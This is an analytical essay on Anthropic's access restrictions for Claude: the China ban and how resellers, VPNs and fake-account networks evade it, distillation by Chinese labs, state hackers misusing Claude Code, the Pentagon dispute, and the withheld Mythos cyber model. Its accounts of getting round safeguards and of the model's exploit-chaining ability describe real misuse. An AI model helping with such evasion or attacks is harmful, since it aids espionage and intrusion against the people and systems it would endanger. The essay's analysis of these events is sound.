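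That sum covers every kind of violation of Anthropic's usage policies or commercial terms, not just revenue from China, and the filing does not identify the customers. Sostav counts unauthorised resale and use in unsupported countries among the violations but gives no share for either. If customers in unsupported regions accounted for 18% of the lower estimate, or 13% of the higher one, Anthropic earned about $300 million from them in nine months, about as much as it said the 2025 ban would cost.

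The estimate is also Anthropic's own, and the company said it might change as it uncovers violations it had missed. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not passed judgment on the filing's accuracy.

Anthropic records revenue as it provides the service, so customers who break its regional policy have already added to its sales by the time it finds them. It said it expanded its detection systems in August and September 2026 and expected these customers' share of revenue to fall. It also warned investors that some users would come back through replacement accounts. Kommersant says Anthropic has become stricter because it wants to remove such customers before its coming share sale.

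### Ordinary users in China and Hong Kong

The WIRED article *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes an underground economy for Claude. Some users disguise their location, and others buy an account from a reseller. Start-ups and professional users often use intermediaries, who buy access outside China and pass it on to customers inside. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, people soon posted their impressions on Chinese social media.

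Most of the users WIRED describes are programmers, who choose Claude because it writes better code. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who studied the resale market, told the magazine that Chinese models were still six to nine months behind American ones. If that is right, the ban denies people something valuable, which also gives people with bad intentions a reason to evade it.

Anthropic seems to enforce its ban more strictly than OpenAI. WIRED reports that people in China can generally keep a ChatGPT account if they disguise their location and payment details. Claude users who take the same precautions often complain that their accounts are suspended without warning. An Anthropic spokesman said that the company uses identity checks and other methods, and has disrupted networks that supplied access to Claude in China.

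Around the beginning of October 2026, many users in Hong Kong lost their Claude accounts. Anthropic does not support Claude in Hong Kong, so residents usually reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their traffic appear to come from somewhere else. CNews' *Россиянам приготовиться. Claude массово блокирует пользователей за использование VPN* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, reports that one user received an email about "suspicious signals" on his account. Another hurried to back up his data before the same thing happened to him. Nobody has published how many accounts were involved, and Anthropic had not announced a new policy on VPNs at the time.

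Anthropic does publish its total number of bans, and the table gives the figures for the three most recent half-years. The first row comes from Anthropic (2025) and the last from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The figures for the second half of 2025 are Anthropic's, as reported in *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*. The final column is calculated from the others.

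| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The number of bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but Anthropic does not say how many were for regional violations. Its *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as one ground for a ban, along with repeated violations of its usage policy and breaches of its terms of service. The increase may reflect more evasion, better detection, the growth of Claude, or automated sign-ups by spammers, so it doesn't show that the regional ban became more effective.

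The appeals give a rough idea of how often Anthropic bans users by mistake. It reversed at least 42,000 bans in six months, and the success rate of appeals more than tripled. If all banned users had been banned by mistake as often as those who appealed, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. The true number is probably much lower, because people who know they broke the rules have little reason to appeal.

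Even a perfect appeals process would not help most users in Hong Kong. A student there who used Claude for homework broke the regional rule, so an honest reviewer would uphold the ban. Overturned bans measure only how often Anthropic misapplied its rules, so they leave out the harmless people it excluded correctly.

### Distillation by Chinese laboratories

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. According to an AFP report carried by Free Malaysia Today, Anthropic counted about 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fake accounts, with MiniMax responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges. The three companies concentrated on programming, the use of software tools and the reasoning a model needs to carry out long tasks by itself. Anthropic said they got round its ban on commercial access from China through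 services that ran large networks of fake accounts. OpenAI made similar accusations to US lawmakers the same month.

By September the numbers were much larger. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) summarises a threat report in which Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of secretly using Claude: SenseTime, Xiaomi, MiniMax and the four in this table.

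| Laboratory | Exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it | Period in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | June to July |

Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured. At its peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent almost three million requests a day. Anthropic said Alibaba used the answers to train several versions of its Qwen models.

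Anthropic said that some of this traffic came from Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarding their own customers' questions to Claude and presenting its answers as the work of their own models. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) adds that Anthropic did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers. Anthropic found sensitive information in some of the exchanges, including material from multinational companies and people linked to states. The exchange counts may therefore include ordinary use of Claude under another name as well as the collection of training data.

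If these figures are right, the ban did not stop the companies it was most clearly aimed at. Alibaba is one of the best-known companies in China, and the 2025 rule clearly excludes it. Anthropic attributes more than nine times as many exchanges to Alibaba as it did to all three laboratories in February. Better detection may explain some of the difference. Either way, Claude had answered more than 151 million requests before Anthropic published its account.

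Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses. US agencies support some of its claims, though the US government is not neutral either. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, had systematically drawn on American models since 2024, including those of OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic could strengthen its case by letting an independent group examine the account records.

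The amount of copying also does not show how much it achieved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither disclosure measures what distillation contributed to China's AI sector as a whole. Laboratories with strong researchers and their own computing power would have made good models anyway. Estimating the effect would require comparing versions of a model such as Qwen trained with and without Claude's answers, which only Alibaba could easily do.

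Anthropic's claim that copied models will lack safeguards also needs its own evidence, because a model trained on Claude's answers might learn to refuse some of the requests Claude refuses. Researchers could test this by giving the same dangerous requests to Claude and to the models Anthropic says were copied from it. If the copies refused far less often, distillation would have increased the risk of misuse as well as the competition Anthropic faces.

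### GTG-1002 and military users

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's share prospectus, as relayed by CTB with Zhou Zhou, the company concluded with "high confidence" in September 2025 that a hacking group with Chinese state support had manipulated Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into about 30 targets worldwide. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the group succeeded in a small number of cases. The attribution to China is Anthropic's own, as is the description of the campaign as the first recorded large cyberattack to run without substantial human involvement.

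Anthropic already refused users in China when the group gained access. Its ownership rule, announced the same month, would have done little to stop the group, since state hackers do not disclose who employs them. The case supports Anthropic's belief that hostile state groups want to use Claude, but it also suggests that a regional ban does little to keep out the users Anthropic has most reason to fear.

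Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* describes further examples from the September 2026 threat report. One user in China prepared a technical proposal of more than 200 pages for a naval defence system. He had posed as a supplier to the US defence industry, but Anthropic believed he was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer. Another user wrote around 16 programs for electronic warfare and attacks on air defences, with targets in Taiwan in the default scenario. Anthropic linked that account to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. Anthropic also reported surveillance of Uyghurs living outside China.

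These users could presumably have used a Chinese model without breaking any rule. Tom's Hardware suggests that they chose Claude because it was better or more convenient for the work. People rarely use a false identity to get a tool that is no better than one they already have, so Claude probably added something to what they could already do. The size of that marginal risk is unknown, and an engineer who prefers Claude might have finished the same proposal a few weeks later with another model.

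### What a leaky ban achieves

Ownership is a crude sign of what a customer intends, since most Chinese-owned companies presumably want Claude for the same ordinary purposes as everyone else. Anthropic can answer that its rule concerns who can give a company orders, but by that standard the rule covers too little. Chinese officials could also put heavy pressure on an American manufacturer with most of its factories in China, yet that manufacturer passes the ownership test and loses access only for its staff in China.

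The ban probably works best on law-abiding companies. A Chinese-owned bank in Singapore is unlikely to lie to a supplier about its shareholders, because it answers to lawyers and regulators. Anthropic's argument from legal compulsion is also about such companies, since a firm that obeys contracts will usually obey its government too. The ban therefore does most to address legal compulsion, though Anthropic has published no example of it, and has done much less about distillation and espionage, of which Anthropic has published several examples.

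Critics can reasonably say that the ban shuts out ordinary users while determined ones get in, and the Hong Kong bans and the distillation figures fit that description. But many ordinary programmers in China also use Claude through intermediaries, which reduces both the harm and the benefit of the ban. These programmers can lose their accounts and their work at any time, and they have to trust resellers who can probably read everything they send.

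Defenders of bans that can be evaded usually argue that they still make access more expensive and less reliable. A laboratory that cannot buy Claude directly has to pay for thousands of accounts and replace them as Anthropic closes them, and it can't plan around a service that may stop working tomorrow. However, nobody has published an estimate of what this costs, and the distillation campaigns suggest that large companies can bear it. Infobae reports that Zhipu tried to draw on the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, found its defences too hard to overcome and turned to the older Opus 4.6. This was a success for Fable's safeguards rather than for the regional ban, which covered both models and which Zhipu had already evaded.

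Evading the ban can also make users easier to detect. Someone who disguises their location, borrows a payment card and shares an account pattern with hundreds of others leaves traces that an honest customer doesn't. Once Anthropic finds these traces, it can close the account for breaking the regional rule without having to prove what the user meant to do, which helps because harmful requests are hard to recognise. Anthropic also learned something about Chinese military research that it would have missed if the engineers had used an open-weight model on their own machines.

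Anthropic could have monitored dangerous users in China without a ban, and the ban may make them harder to find by giving harmless people a reason to hide too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200,000 people in China use Claude from behind a false location, and that 200 of them work for hacking groups or weapons laboratories. If a system detected these disguised users, only one in every thousand would be dangerous. If Anthropic let the others register under their own names, far fewer accounts would be disguised, and each disguised account would deserve more suspicion. However, the dangerous users might then register as ordinary companies, and Anthropic would have to judge them by their requests alone.

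Detection also tends to come late. By the time they were detected, the naval proposal ran to more than 200 pages and GTG-1002 had broken into some of its targets. Closing an account prevents further use, but the user keeps the work already done and, as Anthropic told its investors, may return under another name.

Anthropic could help settle some of this by publishing how many accounts it bans for regional violations and how long those accounts usually stay open. The resale price of Claude would also help. If resellers charge much more than Anthropic does, the ban is making access expensive, and if they charge about the same or less, it is mostly a nuisance.

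The effect on Chinese safety researchers is harder to judge. The three tests apply regardless of what a person is working on, so a researcher at a university in Beijing who wants to study how Claude fails is in the same position as an engineer at a weapons laboratory. Kembery and Reed warned about this kind of delay to safety research.

The ban restricts the use of a product, so researchers can still exchange papers and meet at conferences. Chinese scientists at universities in supported countries can also keep using Claude. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told WIRED that Chinese policymakers and engineers are fairly relaxed about adopting American ideas, regardless of relations between the two governments. But researchers who cannot run the same tests on the same model will find it harder to check one another's results. Anthropic could reduce this problem by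 vetting individual researchers and giving them monitored accounts, much as OpenAI did for its four university partners during the release of GPT-2. The main difficulty is that Anthropic's own argument about compulsion would apply to them too, because Chinese officials could pressure a vetted professor just as they could a company. Limiting access to a few projects would at least give officials less to gain by doing so.

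## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic bans Chinese-controlled companies entirely, but it refused the US defence department only two uses of Claude and allowed most others. It wanted to keep the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, as a customer. In their 2026 dispute, the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued in two courts. It won one case in August and lost the other in September.

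### The two refused uses

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the defence department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations among the permitted uses. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding to.

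In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all contracts for AI services.

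Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. That would imply the government needed Claude, even though the supply chain risk designation would imply Claude was too dangerous to use.

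Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies that depended on it six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March.

### Anthropic's reasons and the department's reply

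Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Models like Claude sometimes make skewed or mistaken judgments, and the risk grows when no person checks each step. This objection is temporary and testable. If Claude made fewer fatal errors than trained soldiers in realistic exercises, Anthropic would have to drop the objection or find another reason for the limit.

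Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance would apply even if Claude made no mistakes. It argued that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei's public statement gave the example of records of people's movements and web browsing, which the government can buy without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. A better model would do this more effectively, so the objection grows stronger as the technology improves. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

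The department replied that the elected government decides, within the law, how the military operates, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes his spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the department had no interest in the uses Anthropic feared: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

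If Parnell was right, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the department very little. They might still have mattered later, because the meaning of "lawful" can change. Government lawyers interpret surveillance law, often in secret, and the main US rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that the department can rewrite. A contract would have kept the limits in place after such a change. The department had reason to object to this, since a company would be holding the military to a policy the government had abandoned.

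The department has a strong argument about who should command the armed forces, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. It is less clear that a company must therefore sell on the government's terms. Anthropic could not stop the department from using another product for surveillance, and Amodei offered to help it switch suppliers.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a narrower case for the department on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier becoming essential to military work while keeping control over lawful uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what the product will do. The six-month phase-out gives this some support, since it suggests the department could not replace Claude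 immediately.

### Refusing a use to a continuing customer

A developer that supplies a model to a government but refuses certain uses depends on the government to keep its word. If the developer refuses the government altogether, it keeps the model and needs no promises, and officials have to find another supplier.

For ordinary customers, Anthropic trains Claude to avoid harmful behaviour, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop dangerous activity, and makes users accept a usage policy. Claude Gov has weaker monitoring, which records a risk score for each request but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot read the department's requests, or change or switch off a model once the department has it. The limits on military use existed only in the contract.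 If an official had used Claude to compile files on thousands of American protesters, Anthropic would probably not have known.

Anthropic therefore lacked most of the powers that structured access normally gives a developer. It could refuse to supply the next version, and a whistleblower might reveal a breach, but neither would stop a secret project in time. The contract's limits probably worked best on officials who meant to respect them. A department lawyer might well reject a surveillance project that broke the contract, even if the project was otherwise legal.

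Refusing particular uses preserves more of the benefits than a complete refusal would. Intelligence analysts, for example, could keep using Claude for foreign reports. The developer also stays in contact with the customer and may learn what the customer wants to do next.

A limit that the developer can enforce gives the customer more reason to distrust the product. The department first argued in court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation, but later dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might secretly train an updated version to behave differently. If Anthropic could do this, it might be able to enforce its limits, but commanders would also have a reason to worry. If only a contract restricted the department, it had little to fear from Anthropic, but the limits did little to protect Americans.

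### The two court rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. The laws define a supply chain risk differently, which largely explains why the cases had opposite results.

| | Case in California | Case in Washington, D.C. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate it |
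| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Why the department acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| In force in November 2026 | No | Yes |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. She pointed out that the department had given the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, with both limits already in place. The case for the designation rested entirely on a four-page memo that Emil Michael, a senior official at the department, wrote after Hegseth had announced the decision. In the memo, Michael called Anthropic a hostile party. Two days after the date on the memo, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier, as long as it did so lawfully.

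The appeals court in Washington had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

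In September the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic had acted from good motives but held that motives did not matter under this law. It counted training Claude to refuse some tasks as manipulating how the product works. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the court also found that the department had skipped required procedures, an error the court considered harmless. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law required malicious intent.

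The two courts also read the evidence differently. Steptoe reports that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms. Judge Lin had already examined what appear to be the same incidents. The first involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the second, an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, which RedState identifies as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael himself wrote in a memo that the existing terms clearly permitted the use.

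These facts make the department's fear seem less justified than the majority's ruling suggests. But the majority asked whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, which did not require it to decide whether the fear was correct. It also resolved doubts about the law's meaning in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

The September ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in work for the department. Other federal agencies can still use Anthropic's products (Associated Press, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, myMotherLode). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic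 Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of 20 November the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case.

### What rival developers supplied

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors" who had never raised the same concerns. Axios reported that week that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for work on classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the department's break with Anthropic.

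OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that its agreement with the department prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But the contract language that OpenAI published allowed the department to use its models for all lawful purposes, and the clause on autonomous weapons applied only where law, regulation or department policy already required human control. OpenAI also said that it would run the models in the cloud with its own safeguards, and within days it added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei, whose company was losing the business that OpenAI had just won, dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater".

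The department therefore had other suppliers almost immediately, but Claude was still hard to give up. Hegseth had praised its "exquisite capabilities", and officials kept discussing Anthropic's newer Mythos model after the designation. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials cite this interest as a sign of the harm the exclusion could do. Most of that harm falls on work that Anthropic was willing to support, such as intelligence analysis and cyber operations.

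The refusal is much less likely to have prevented either of the uses Anthropic opposed. The facts Judge Lin set out do not show the department using Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. If Parnell described its intentions correctly, the department intended neither use. Otherwise, it could try them with a model from xAI, or from OpenAI if its lawyers found the use lawful.

The refusal may have affected the terms others obtained. OpenAI added its explicit surveillance clause during a public argument that Anthropic had started, and the department accepted it. But OpenAI might have asked for the clause anyway, and outsiders cannot see how the department applies it.

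The dispute could also discourage developers from refusing in future. The former officials argue that companies cannot promise safe products if the department may exclude them over any safeguard it dislikes. More than a hundred worried business customers had contacted Anthropic before the first court order protected it. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence-related clients and several billion dollars in 2026. A smaller developer that saw those figures might sign rather than refuse.

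### "If we refuse, someone else will supply it"

The replaceability argument is a common defence of supplying a dangerous product. According to this argument, if one company refuses, another will provide the same thing, so the refusal changes nothing and the company does no wrong by supplying it. The factual claim about what happens after a refusal could be mistaken, and so could the moral conclusion drawn from it.

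The factual claim is true only if the substitute is as good, arrives as quickly and comes on the same terms. It is often at least partly false, as it was with Claude. But a worse substitute can do more harm. If a rival's model were less reliable at telling soldiers from civilians, a department determined to build an autonomous weapon might kill more people by mistake with that model than with Claude.

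The claim also assumes that the other suppliers have already decided. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three rivals could supply the model and each independently has a 50% chance of refusing. The chance that all three refuse, so that Anthropic's refusal leaves the department with no supplier, is 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the refused use would cause 1,000 units of harm, Anthropic's refusal prevents 125 units on average. Once one rival agrees to supply an equally good model, the refusal prevents none. If Axios was right about xAI, it had agreed to supply its models before Anthropic's deadline expired, though they may not have been as good as Anthropic's.

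One company's refusal can encourage rivals to refuse too, or it can make the contract more attractive to them by removing a competitor. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but OpenAI kept its agreement with the department.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one person's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes just one bean from every bowl. The villagers are as hungry as before, but no bandit has made a difference that any villager could notice.

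Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice should count as a fraction of a noticeable harm, not as zero. In his example, each bandit took a hundredth of a lunch from a hundred people, which adds up to one lunch. The same reasoning applies to a surveillance system with many suppliers. One company might transcribe telephone calls, another might recognise faces, and a third might supply a language model to summarise the results. None of them can excuse itself by saying that its part made little difference to any particular citizen.

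However, this answers a different excuse from the one in Anthropic's case. If a spare bandit is waiting outside the village to replace anyone who drops out, a bandit who stays at home saves no beans, and dividing the harm into fractions does not change that. Glover thought that people who use this excuse often overlook side effects, such as the influence of a refusal on others. If there are none, someone who judges actions only by their results has no objection left.

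Glover also considered a principle from the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who wrote that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover was wary of the principle because it can put a person's wish to avoid doing wrong ahead of other people's welfare.

### Complicity

Defenders of refusal can accept the factual claim and still reject the moral conclusion, because they can hold that taking part in a wrong is itself wrong even if it would have happened anyway. Christopher Kutz developed this idea in *Complicity* (2000), using the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would have burned even if any one crew had been absent. Kutz argues that each airman was still accountable because he intentionally joined in what the crews did together.

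Anthropic's own explanation partly follows this line. Amodei said the company could not "in good conscience" accept the department's terms, and Anthropic told the court that dropping its limits would contradict its deeply held values. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Catholic theologians who supported the company's request for a rehearing argued that its position conforms with Catholic teaching.

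A company selling a general-purpose model is less clearly complicit. Kutz's airmen shared the aim of destroying Dresden, whereas a developer that sells Claude for paperwork does not share the aim of an official who uses it to watch dissidents. The developer's position is worse if the customer has asked it to remove a ban on that use, because it can no longer say it had not considered the possibility. Even then, it is less directly involved in the wrong than a company that builds a surveillance system to order.

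The complicity argument also raises awkward questions about the uses Anthropic allowed. Offensive cyber operations and weapons development can kill innocent people, and the limit on mass surveillance protects only Americans. Anthropic can answer that democracies need to defend themselves, and that a government's power over its own citizens is especially dangerous because it can undermine the elections that hold the government to account. This is a political judgment about which uses are wrong, and complicity becomes relevant only after someone has made it.

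Even then, refusing may make matters worse. Bernard Williams (1973) imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and push the research further. Williams used the case to show that people's own commitments give them reasons that a simple count of results leaves out. But the victims of the extra weapons would have little reason to admire George's refusal. A developer in his position might do more good by staying and arguing for tighter limits, although the department had already rejected the limits Anthropic proposed.

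The complicity argument can justify Anthropic's refusal even if every rival immediately supplies an equally capable model. Anthropic would avoid taking part in the surveillance, but its refusal would prevent no harm because Claude's marginal risk would be zero. To claim that it had protected the people under surveillance, the company would need evidence that its refusal had stopped some of it, such as a project that the department abandoned because no other supplier would take it on.

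## Claude Mythos Preview and its approved partners

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after it rejected the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Only about 50 organisations could use it, and only for cybersecurity. Anthropic hoped they would fix important software before hackers had an equally capable model.

### Why Anthropic withheld the model

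All large programs contain mistakes. Those that let an outsider crash a machine, steal data or take control are called vulnerabilities, and a working method of abusing one is called an exploit. Finding either used to take rare skill, but according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview surpassed all but the most skilled people at both. Within weeks it had found thousands of vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

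Anthropic worried more about exploits than about vulnerabilities. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that their greatest concern was Mythos Preview's ability to turn separate flaws into a complete attack. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had exploited a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably in a test built on those flaws. But the test left out some of Firefox's protections, and nearly every success depended on the same two flaws.

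*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version, which AISI tested in May, finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished a second simulation, centred on industrial systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the first version had never finished.

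These simulations were easier than many real targets because nobody was defending the networks and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it network access, but could not say whether well-defended systems were at risk. Outside testers quoted in Anthropic's system card also reported that the model found no new way to escape a properly configured, up-to-date test environment.

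Anthropic withheld the model because of its own view of the danger from hacking, not because a rule required it. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published commitments on dangerous models. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, remained low. It could have reversed the decision without breaking a promise.

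### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the programme for approved users Project Glasswing. Its 11 named partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and reuse). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free use ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

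The partners received a model with fewer restrictions than ordinary customers would get. Anthropic's safeguard classifiers sorted risky use into three classes: work that is almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm; work that is sometimes innocent but could do great harm, such as developing exploits; and work that is usually innocent, such as looking for vulnerabilities. For Glasswing partners, the classifiers only alerted Anthropic. In a general release, the company planned to block all of the first class and most of the second. Defenders sometimes need to build an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Blocking exploits would have prevented some of the work Anthropic wanted done, so the company relied on vetting the users instead.

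On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to its approved partners. They included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, and firms or charities whose code many others use. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement did not list, before it got access. Such requirements make sense because anyone who breaks into a partner's systems may be able to use the model too.

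On 6 October Anthropic introduced a larger programme with three levels of access for security professionals, who apply for the level that suits their work. It announced that Glasswing members would move to the "Specialized Access" level.

### The case for a head start

Attackers can no longer exploit a vulnerability once everyone has installed the fix, even if they later get an equally good model. The refusal therefore only has to last long enough for people to find the vulnerabilities, then make and install the fixes. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, which gave defenders until at least December.

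A head start for patching software is a better reason to restrict a model than OpenAI had for delaying GPT-2, because no patch protects readers from misleading text. Unlike an ordinary refusal, a head start also has a benefit that remains after substitute models arrive, since a repair reduces the harm a hostile project can do with any model.

A general release would have given defenders and attackers the model on the same day. Far more defenders could have taken part, and they would have found many of the same flaws. But an attacker can use a flaw immediately, while a defender has to confirm it, write a repair and persuade people to install it. The head start is worth most if defenders can do much of that work before attackers catch up.

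Attackers may have caught up sooner than Anthropic hoped. *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, from The Decoder, reports that AISI estimated in February that AI models' cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and that by May both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded that trend. The newer Mythos Preview still outperformed GPT-5.5 in AISI's tests, so Anthropic's partners kept some advantage over GPT-5.5 users.

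### How many flaws were repaired

In its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, Anthropic announced that the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in the two most serious grades, high and critical. Neither Anthropic nor the partners published how many of these had been checked or repaired. Anthropic said that details of unrepaired flaws would put users at risk. However, totals alone would have revealed little to an attacker.

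Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported finding 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla reported finding and fixing 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

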